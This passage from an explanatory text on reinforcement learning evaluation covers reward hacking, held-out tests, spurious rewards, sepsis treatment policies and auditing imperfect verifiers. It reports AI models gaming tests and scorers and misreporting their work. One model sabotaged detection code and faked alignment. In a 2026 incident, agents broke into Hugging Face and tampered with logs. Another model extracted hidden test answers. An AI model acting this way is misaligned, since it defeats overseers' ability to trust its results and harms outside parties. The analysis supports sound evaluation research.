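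Agents can exploit flaws in their environment even when the score is sound. Baker and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding one team for staying hidden and the other for finding them. In an early version, the playing area had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. After the researchers added boundaries, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because agents could push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. The surfing seekers did find the hiders, so the score correctly recorded a success.

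The distinction matters because a designer usually fixes a flawed score by changing what earns points, and a loose environment by repairing the simulator or adding a rule. The boundary is blurred, since Baker and colleagues also added a penalty for leaving the playing area. If a coding agent edits its own tests, the designer could change the score to penalise the edit, or change the environment by making the test files read-only.

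Dharna and colleagues collected failures from many kinds of system, including some that do not use reinforcement learning. They chose the cases because they were surprising, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking can also affect how a model behaves outside the tasks where it learned to cheat. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at the AI company Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by training it on invented documents or by describing the methods in its prompt. One method was to end the test program early with a code that signals success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding environments from Anthropic's own training,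 chosen because they were open to this kind of cheating.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims while planning otherwise. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. They call this emergent misalignment, because nothing in the training rewarded the other behaviours.

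Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations like those it had trained on, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and "inoculation prompting" were all effective. In inoculation prompting, the model is told during training that cheating is acceptable in these tasks. It still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour mostly did not spread beyond the cheating.

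The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the spread depends on what the model associates with cheating. If pretraining text links cheating with dishonesty and malice, rewarding forbidden cheating may strengthen all three together. Permitting the cheating breaks that link but doesn't fix the scorer, so a developer who relies on it still gets code that passes tests without working.

The researchers told the model about the cheats and picked environments where the cheats would work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reward hacking can cause wider misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how often it does so in ordinary training. Some of the tests were also artificial, and a model may act differently in real use.

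### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had found a way to communicate.

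*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by Greenblatt and two METR staff members. Much of the agents' work concerned the scorer. Within four hours, they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together on how to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

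Accounts of the agents' motive differ. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Small (2026), in *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*, reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to cheat by looking for answers online, which the company calls reward hacking. The difference matters for prevention because keeping the answers out of reach would stop an agent that is looking for them, but not one that is studying the scorer.

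This is stronger evidence of interest in scoring than a remark about hidden tests in a model's reasoning, because the agents put days of work into it. It does not prove that they valued a high score for its own sake, since they may have treated passing the test as their assigned task and the scorer as an obstacle. Either way, Gao and colleagues' experiments did not cover this behaviour. In 2022, the researchers considered their models too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

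### Is reward hacking a fixable bug?

Some of these failures can be fixed like ordinary software bugs. A developer notices the exploit, corrects the score or the environment, and trains again. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that earned rewards in the video game Pokémon Red for seeing new screens. It stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept producing slightly different images. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent left to explore.

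After other fixes, agents found new exploits. In the strategy game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which had regenerating shields. The agents let the shields recover to damage them again. After the researchers fixed this, the agents found a way to break the simulator. The hide-and-seek agents went from running away to surfing on boxes, and also learned to push ramps out through the walls of the playing area.

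The theorem on hackable rewards implies that the series of corrections may never end. Correcting how the proxy ranks one pair of policies leaves other pairs wrongly ranked, unless the corrected proxy ranks every policy as the true reward does. But developers can accept an imperfect ranking if the remaining errors are hard to find or too small to matter, and a better judge partly achieved this in the rubric study. They can also stop optimising while the true result is still rising, if they have an independent way to measure it.

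The objection is most convincing for narrow tasks where a person can see the failure, as with an agent that stares at flowers. It is weaker when a wrong result looks like a success, or when a more capable policy can find exploits that its predecessor missed. Even when people notice a problem, they may not fix it in time. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI found that the behaviour behind the July break-in had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. The company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, so fixing the security holes would address only part of the cause.

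## Held-out tests of the trained policy

To stop training before the true result starts to fall, a developer needs a measure of that result that training has not influenced. In supervised learning, developers can simply set aside some labelled examples. A reinforcement learner generates its own experience, so developers have to hold back some of the tasks or environments that produce it.

| Held out | Example | What a good score is evidence for |
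|---|---|---|
| Levels | Mazes that did not appear in training | The policy copes with other levels from the same generator |
| Tasks | New mathematics questions, or bugs in unfamiliar software | The skill carries over to similar tasks |
| Simulators | A second physics simulator, or the real robot | The policy does not depend on the quirks of one simulator |
| Patient records | Patients from other hospitals | The estimated benefit is not peculiar to one hospital |
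| Random seeds | Repeated training runs | The training method works reliably |

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. Repeating a training run with new seeds tests the training method rather than any one policy. In a game with generated levels, the seed can also determine the level, in which case testing a policy on held-out seeds tests it on levels that were not used in training.

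### Testing where the agent trained

For years, researchers usually tested an agent in the environment where it had trained, and the most common benchmarks encouraged this practice (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). It makes sense for a chess program, which will only play chess. It also seemed reasonable for Atari video games, long the standard benchmark, because the aim was to master each game and every attempt produced new experience.

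New attempts can pass through nearly the same states as earlier ones, so an agent can score well by memorising a route. Some researchers tried to prevent this by adding randomness, for example by starting the agent at random points, but Cobbe and colleagues cite experiments in which such measures often failed.

They built CoinRun, the coin-collecting game described earlier, to measure the problem. A program generates each level from a seed, so the supply is practically unlimited. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on new levels throughout, then tested each agent on unseen levels without further training. They repeated the experiment five times. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a small network and by a deeper one.

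| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With the small network, training on 100 levels gave the highest training score and the lowest score on unseen levels, so a researcher who saw only the training scores would have picked the worst agent.

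Agents needed even more variety in mazes. Those trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of them but only 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed at about 128,000 training mazes. Standard remedies from supervised learning, such as randomly altering the training images, helped in CoinRun. Researchers had seldom used them in reinforcement learning, presumably because they weren't measuring the gap and so saw no need to.

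In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the test to Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, adding levels eventually raised the training score too. The researchers attribute this to easier levels teaching skills that help with harder ones.

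The researchers also imitated the Atari set-up by giving the agent the same levels in the same order in every attempt. In most games, the agent became competent at the first several levels. When they put the levels in random order, the agent turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Separate test levels then became common. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition built on Procgen. Its organisers believed it was the first competition to focus on generalisation across a broad set of generated tasks. By 2022, when *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* appeared, researchers commonly trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested on the full range of levels.

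Held-out levels share with the training levels any feature that the generator never varies. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is at the far end of every training and held-out level, so an agent can solve 98% of new levels and still run past a coin that someone has moved. To detect this, the tester has to suspect that the coin's position matters and change it.

### Held-out tasks for language models

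Test questions for a language model have to be absent from its pretraining text as well as from its reinforcement learning. Developers cannot easily guarantee this for a public benchmark, since people post the questions and solutions online. They can instead use questions written after the model's training data were collected, such as those from the latest AIME competition.

However, recent competitions have few questions. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, as researchers use them, have 30 each, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model can solve half of all such questions, its score on a random 30 has a standard error of about 9 points. Researchers often average 8 or 16 attempts at each question. This reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers, but not in the choice of questions.

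The starting score also depends on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the starting model with a better prompt, which requires no further training. Several published gains look smaller against that baseline. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) calls for more reliable and standardised evaluation, and its code, prompts and outputs are public so that others can check its comparisons.

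Tests of coding agents should usually hold out whole software projects. Two bugs in the same project share most of the surrounding code, so a model that has repaired one has an advantage with the other. A score on new bugs in familiar projects measures only how well the model works in those projects, and most users also need to know how well it works in others.

### How selection uses up a validation set

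Developers use validation scores to choose checkpoints (versions of the policy saved during training), settings and rewards. If they try ten rewards with five settings each and save 20 checkpoints from each run, they have 1,000 versions to choose from.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 checkpoints from the same run, and each would solve 60% of tasks in the long run. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about 67% on 500 validation tasks and about 87% on 30. Checkpoints from the same run make similar mistakes, so the best score is inflated by less than this, but the developer can't tell how much less without fresh tasks.

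A developer who chooses between rewards by validation score will also favour any reward that teaches the policy a trick the validation scorer accepts. Searches like Eureka's have the same problem. Testing the winning policy on new tasks removes any advantage it got from luck on the validation tasks, but does not expose the trick if the same scorer marks the new tasks.

A test set becomes a validation set as soon as a developer changes the reward because of its results. In CoinRun, developers can fix this by generating more levels. Mathematics and software tasks are harder to replace, so developers need to limit how often they look at the final results. A public benchmark also becomes a validation set when a whole field uses it, because researchers keep and publish the methods that do well on it.

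### Random rewards that appeared to work

MATH500 had been public for years when researchers began using it to compare rewards for language models. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that such comparisons could be very misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the rule for scoring a response 1 or 0. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

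| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. In other model families, Llama and OLMo, most models did not improve or got worse with spurious rewards, meaning rewards unrelated to correctness. Shao and colleagues also reran two methods described earlier, training on one problem and training on majority votes. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on others.

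The model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no means of running it. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without 28.0%. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to over 90%. This increase can explain only part of the gain in accuracy. If those two accuracies stayed the same, a model that used code every time would score 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, whereas the actual gain was 21.4 points.

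Random rewards should have no average effect, because they push each response up as often as down. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the observed effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability, typically to 20% either way. Clipping leaves a net upward push on a token whose probability has fallen below the lower limit, and a net downward push on one whose probability has risen above the upper limit. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so only the net upward push can occur. Clipping would therefore strengthen whatever the model already tended to write.

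### Testing the same rewards on fresh problems

Training that strengthens a model's existing behaviour raises its test score if that behaviour includes reproducing memorized answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked whether Qwen had been trained on the benchmarks by giving it the first 60% of each question and asking it to continue. The table gives the share of questions for which each model reproduced the rest word for word.

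| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 questions. A model can't deduce the missing 40% of a question, so this is very strong evidence that test questions were in the training data (contamination).

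The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. They trained on 700 problems and kept 300 for validation, in separate experiments with five-step and ten-step calculations. Answers often had many decimal places, so a pass-or-fail reward would almost always have been 0. For an answer a when the true value was b, they used

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1),

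with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the true value is 100, an answer of 100.2 earns 0.899 and an answer of 101 earns 0.495.

With this reward, Qwen improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve performance, while rewarding wrong answers made it collapse.

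Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's ability in mathematics, explains the gains from random rewards. The arithmetic test alone does not quite establish this, because it also differs from MATH500 in its task, which is long calculations with decimals, and in its reward, which was graded instead of pass or fail. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison, since its questions resemble those of AIME 2024 but were written after the models' training data was collected. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised AIME 2024 scores by 10.2 points, while the rewards other than true answers changed AIME 2025 scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Both tests have only 30 questions, but contamination would produce this kind of difference.

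Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reply that neither clipping nor contamination fully explains the gains from random rewards. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of Qwen's tokens. Removing it often improved the MATH500 score, while keeping it could lower the score. Random rewards without clipping also raised the MATH500 score of a Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although training broke down soon afterwards. A smaller Qwen model gained little, even though it may also have been contaminated. They propose that the gains depend on whether a model is already strong on the task.

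The Llama result is weaker evidence against contamination than it first appears, because Chen and colleagues themselves describe that model's base and its teacher as contaminated on MATH500. Their theory explains why random rewards disrupt strong models less, but not why those models improve. They calculate that when a coin toss decides the rewards for a group of G responses, of which c are correct, the average loss of useful training signal is c(G − c)/G. This loss shrinks as c approaches G, but it equals the whole signal when every reward is right, so on average random rewards leave no useful signal at any level of ability.

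The effect of random rewards also depends on the algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that under random rewards, performance stayed flat with some simpler policy-gradient methods but could rise or fall considerably with GRPO and PPO. On a small problem without a language model, GRPO still favoured choices that had been more likely at the start. *Mirage or Method?* links such effects to how well a model can already do the task, which is close to Chen and colleagues' view.

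*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumption is doubtful, because a model that had learned to reason better would produce the same pattern.

Gupta and Joshi consider the explanation unsettled as of October 2026 because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Whichever explanation is right, a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful, so a developer comparing rewards should include a random one as a control, use problems newer than the model, and test more than one model family.

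### Estimating a policy from records

In medicine, a held-out test can be unethical. A researcher cannot let an untested policy treat patients to find out whether they survive, but can estimate its results from records of what doctors did. This is off-policy evaluation. It extends the importance weighting described earlier to a whole course of treatment. If the new policy is π and the doctors' policy is b, a record with states s and treatments a over T decisions gets the weight

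w = [π(s₁, a₁)/b(s₁, a₁)] × [π(s₂, a₂)/b(s₂, a₂)] × … × [π(s_T, a_T)/b(s_T, a_T)].

Suppose doctors gave a certain dose to 25% of patients in some state, and the new policy would give it to 50%. The ratio is 2, so those records count double. If G is the return in each record, for instance 1 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise, there are two common estimates from n records:

ordinary estimate = Σ wG / n

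weighted estimate = Σ wG / Σ w.

Multiplying the ratios can make the weights extreme. Suppose the new policy always recommends one particular dose, and doctors choose that dose half the time. The ratio for each decision is 1/0.5 = 2 if the doctor chose that dose and 0 otherwise, so a single disagreement makes the weight of the whole record 0. Over 20 decisions, the chance of agreeing every time is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, and a record that does agree every time gets a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million.

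If exactly one of 10,000 records matches, both estimates depend entirely on that patient. If the patient survived, the ordinary estimate puts the survival rate at about 10,500%, which is impossible, and the weighted estimate puts it at 100%. If the patient died, both estimates are 0. The weighted estimate always stays within the range of observed results, so it can look sensible even when it is based on one person.

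Shorter treatments and policies closer to current practice are easier to evaluate. With 12 decisions instead of 20, one record in 4,096 would match. A policy that allows several doses avoids most of the zero weights, but its weights may still be very uneven. The effective sample size, (Σ w)²/Σ w², is a useful check for this. If one record out of 100 has a weight of 50 and the rest have 0.5, the estimate is about as reliable as one from four equally weighted patients.

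Even a large effective sample does not help if the records omit something that influenced the doctors. Suppose 200 patients look identical in the records, but doctors at the bedside can see that half are severely ill. The severely ill have a 40% risk of death and the others 10%, and the dose does not change either risk. Doctors give a high dose to 80 of the severely ill and 20 of the others, and a low dose to everyone else. The death rate is then 34% with the high dose and 16% with the low one. Any estimate based on these records will favour a policy of low doses, although lowering the dose would not prevent any deaths.

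### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from records is the AI Clinician, developed at Imperial College London for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, drugs called vasopressors. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the right balance between the two is still debated, and more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital.

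Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained the system on 17,083 intensive-care patients from Boston hospitals. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* explains that the team divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks, assigned each block to one of 750 states, and had the system suggest a dose of fluid and of vasopressor for each block. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days later. This is close to what patients want and avoids rewarding a good blood pressure reading for its own sake, but it gives a single result for the many decisions made about each patient.

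The researchers built 500 candidate models and chose one by off-policy evaluation, using a lower bound on each model's estimated value. A lower bound penalises models with uncertain estimates, but the best-scoring of 500 models can still owe part of its score to luck. If the models were equally good and their estimates had independent errors of 3 points, the winner would look about 9 points better than it was. Estimates for models fitted to the same patients have related errors, so the real figure would be lower.

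They then tested the chosen model on a second, larger database of patients from other American hospitals. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the model's suggestions. This was a proper external validation in one respect, because they had not used the new patients' data to choose the model.

The held-out test did not show that following the policy's suggestions would save lives. Doctors tend to give unusually large doses to the sickest patients. A policy that always suggested a moderate dose would therefore also seem to do well, since the patients whose doses differed most from its suggestions would be those most likely to die. Grouping patients into 750 states makes this worse because patients whom a doctor could tell apart end up in the same state. Testing on data from new hospitals does not solve the problem if their doctors respond to severity in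 the same way.

Later systems changed parts of the design. Brant, Kennedy and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis*, used records from 14 hospitals in Pennsylvania, focused on the period up to 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, and again rewarded survival to 90 days. They compared their policy with doctors using weighted importance sampling, so the difficulties with weights and missing information remained. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm*, replaced the AI Clinician's learning algorithm.

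Yu and Huang (2023) addressed evaluation, which they call a severe challenge for the field, in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*. They built a reward from factors that cause death and indicators in treatment guidelines, and proposed another off-policy method. More frequent rewards can make learning easier, but guidelines are opinions about good treatment, so the designer has to decide how much weight to give them relative to survival. A 2025 review, *Transforming sepsis management*, lists a study called OVISS as a further successor.

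Researchers can also test how doctors react to such a system without putting anyone at risk. The study of prescription decisions used 24 patient scenarios. The researchers chose half of them so that the AI Clinician's suggestions matched what doctors had done in some and differed in others. Such a test can show whether doctors change their prescriptions, but not whether patients would benefit.

Checking a prediction is much easier than checking a treatment. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a widely used sepsis warning program that, in independent validation, caught only 33% of cases and was right in only 12% of its warnings. Researchers could measure this from patient records, which show who had sepsis. But records never show what would have happened to the same patient on another dose, so a treatment policy eventually needs a controlled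 trial that assigns the suggested treatment at random rather than by the doctor's judgement.

### How scoring rules change a test result

Testers can observe everything a coding agent does and still disagree about its score. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The evaluation estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

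The model often cheated, by METR's definition of exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

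| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

A simple pass rate changes in the same direction. If an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30, it scores 40% when cheating counts as failure and 70% when it counts as success. Discarding the cheated tasks gives 40 out of 70, or 57%. The effect on a time horizon can be much larger, because a few long tasks largely determine where the success rate falls to 50%.

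Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, measures how often the model does the work as asked, but it may underestimate what the model could have done without cheating. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets past the checker. Discarding attempts that involved cheating would be fair if the model cheated on tasks at random, but an agent may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

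METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors based partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. Counting cheating as failure and discarding it both depend on detecting it, because an unnoticed exploit counts as a success under either rule.

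## Held-out checks of the scorer

Marking held-out tasks with the training scorer repeats the scorer's mistakes. For example, if the training tests never include an empty list, an agent whose programs crash on empty lists will also pass held-out tests written the same way.

To find out whether the programs work, the developer needs evidence from a source whose errors differ from those of the training tests. That could be tests written by someone who has not seen the first set, an expert who reads the code, or a record of what happened when people used it. Suppose the training tests pass 10% of wrong programs, and so does a second set. If their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong programs pass both, but if both sets omit the same cases, 10% still do. The judges in the earlier rubric study had this problem of shared errors until the researchers took the rubric away.

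### When reward rises and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the verifier sometimes passes wrong responses. They divide responses into correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response and does not change during training.

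Let p be the share of responses that pass and q the share of those passes that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q), but the average reward is just p. Reward rises while correctness falls whenever

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p).

For example, suppose 60% of responses pass and 10% of those passes are wrong, so 54% of responses pass correctly. If the pass rate rises to 61% and the share of passes that are wrong stays at 10%, correct passes rise by 0.9 points. If that share also rises by about 1.5 points, the gain disappears, and any larger rise makes the policy worse.

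Even though the verifier gives both kinds of pass the same reward, training can favour the wrong ones. In the earlier example of a policy with three possible answers, suppose the first is correct, the second is wrong but passes, and the third fails. Their probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Exact gradient steps raise the logits of the first two in proportion to their current probabilities, so the accepted error pulls further ahead. With very small steps, training goes through these stages:

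| Pass rate | Correct | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 50% |
| 79% | 20% | 59% |
| 91% | 18% | 73% |
| 98% | 12% | 86% |
| 99.6% | 6% | 94% |

If we swap the first two probabilities, the same training removes the accepted error instead, so a verifier's effect depends partly on what the policy already tends to do.

In a neural network, responses share parameters, which adds a second influence. A parameter change that makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over correct responses. Moya and colleagues call this leakage. For instance, training a model to write confident, well-formatted answers may help a wrong answer more than a right one. Leakage can also work the other way, favouring correct responses over accepted errors.

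They tested this in small simulated problems where two-thirds of responses passed at the start. When 10% of those passes were wrong, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### What the training log cannot show

Moya and colleagues prove that checking the training log is not guaranteed to detect this. The log in their proofs contains every prompt, response, reward, policy update and gradient, but its only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts.

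Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs that read dates, and the tests use only dates like 5/5, so a program passes whether it reads the day or the month first. One customer accepts either order, a second needs the day first, and a third needs the month first, but the instructions don't mention date order. The training log would be the same for each customer.

The first customer has no accepted errors and the second has some, so an alarm based on the log would either be false for the first customer or miss the errors for the second. More generally, any such alarm goes off as often when there are no accepted errors as when there are some.

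We can know that some passes are wrong without knowing which ones. Some passing programs are wrong for the second customer and some are wrong for the third, but every program that is right for one customer is wrong for the other. Any method that uses the log to label a passing program as right or wrong must therefore mislabel it for one of them. If the method involves chance, its error rates for the two customers add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

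The same argument applies to reducing accepted errors without identifying each one. A change to training that makes month-first programs rarer helps the second customer and harms the third. Moya and colleagues define selective control as training that lowers the probability of accepted errors without lowering that of correct responses. No method that uses only the log can guarantee selective control for both customers.

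The KL penalty limits the size of a change in the policy but not its direction. At a KL divergence of 0.02, for example, the probability of accepted errors can rise or fall by at most 10 percentage points from its starting value.

The proofs are simple, and the conclusion is nearly true by definition, since no one can tell from pass marks alone what makes a pass wrong. The conclusion is still useful because it shows that a cleverer analysis of reward curves or gradients cannot replace checking the work.

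### Correcting training with audits

In the paper, an audit reveals whether one accepted response is really correct. For the date programs, auditing a single program would be enough to distinguish the second customer from the third.

The simplest correction pushes the policy away from the errors that audits have found. But a wrong program may share most of its code with a right one, so this can make both less likely. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the pass rate. If g is the gradient of the pass rate and h is the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, they add

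−λ [h − (g·h / |g|²) g]

to the usual update, where λ sets the strength. The correction then has no immediate effect on the pass rate, so whatever it takes from accepted errors it adds to correct responses. They prove that this achieves selective control if the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces and the correction outweighs the pressure towards errors.

Covering every error is sufficient but not necessary. A developer can audit a random quarter of the passes and count each error found four times, which gives the right correction on average. The correction is noisy when the sample is small, and it isn't guaranteed to be right on average for kinds of responses the developer never audits.

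To test this on a language model, the researchers gave a small Qwen model six digits and a rule for replacing each with a pair of digits. The answer had twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could pass by copying it. Training lasted 20 rounds, with 16 responses in each. The table shows averages over five runs on test prompts.

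| Training | Passed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO on the verifier alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With every pass audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| With a quarter of passes audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

All three trained policies passed about 99% of the time, so the pass rate could not show that one of them was almost always wrong. Auditing a quarter of the passes took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for auditing them all.

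The simpler correction, which doesn't adjust for the pass rate, did slightly better in the end, with 98.4% correct when every pass was audited. The adjusted version improved sooner, reaching 85.0% on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simpler one. The experiment therefore supports audits much more strongly than it supports the adjustment.

It also made the problem unusually easy to correct. The researchers had trained the model to copy the hint in some of its answers, so audits found errors at once. The labels were also always right. In a real coding task, errors may be rare at first, take many forms and be hard for an auditor to recognise.

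### What depends on the assumptions

Real verifiers do reject correct responses. This only adds to what the log leaves uncertain, so the limits on the log still hold, but it weakens the guarantee for audits. Suppose 50% of responses are correct and pass, and another 20% are correct but rejected. If training changes these to 55% and 10%, the share of correct responses falls from 70% to 65%, even though passes have become more reliable. An audit that samples only passes would miss the drop, so the developer needs to audit some rejections too.

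Developers also change verifiers during training, for instance by adding tests. The equations for growth and control do not cover this, because a new test can change the pass rate even if the policy stays the same. If the new test uses a date like 5/6 and includes the right answer, it also supplies the missing information about correctness.

The most important assumption is that nothing else is known about correctness. A person who reads the log may notice that a program just stores the expected outputs, and will know that the customer did not want this. The proofs do not rule this out, because the reader is using knowledge of the task that is not in the verifier's verdicts. A language model that reads the log can use similar knowledge, but it is then a second scorer with its own errors.

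### How many passes to audit

Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 1% of passes are wrong. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen passes would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 audits without an error support the claim with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the developer needs 459. If the audit does find errors, it has to be larger:

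| Wrong passes found | Audits needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The developer has to choose the number of audits in advance. Adding more audits each time one finds an error, until the result looks acceptable, gives less than 95% confidence. At 20 minutes each, 299 audits take an expert about 100 hours.

A good scorer can also fail this audit. If 0.5% of passes are wrong, the chance of finding none in 299 is only 22%. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 74%. A developer who expects a few errors should therefore plan for a larger audit.

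The calculation assumes that the audited passes are independent. Sixteen passes on the same task may share one mistake, so the developer should draw the audited passes from different tasks. The result is an average over all tasks. To show the same result for each of ten kinds of task, the developer would need 299 clean audits of each kind, or 2,990 in total.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they recognise only 80% of wrong passes, the developer needs 373 clean audits instead of 299. Even 373 may be too few, because the errors that get past the scorer may also be hard for people to spot.

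The share of passes that are wrong can be much higher than the share of wrong responses that pass, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a verifier passes every correct response and 1% of wrong ones, and the policy is right 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 attempts, all 500 correct responses pass, as do 95 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so about 16% of the passes are wrong.

An audit also applies only to the policy that produced the passes. In the earlier example, where a trick passed more often than honest attempts, the odds of the policy using it grew by a factor of 1.9 each round. If the trick accounts for 0.5% of passes today, an audit of 299 passes has a 22% chance of missing it, and after ten rounds it will account for about 75% of passes. Developers therefore need to repeat audits during training, particularly when the pass rate rises quickly.

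### A reward model with an excellent validation score

Developers can check a reward model by holding out some of the human comparisons and counting how often the model predicts which output the person preferred. But a reward model can do almost perfectly on this test and still lead to a bad policy.

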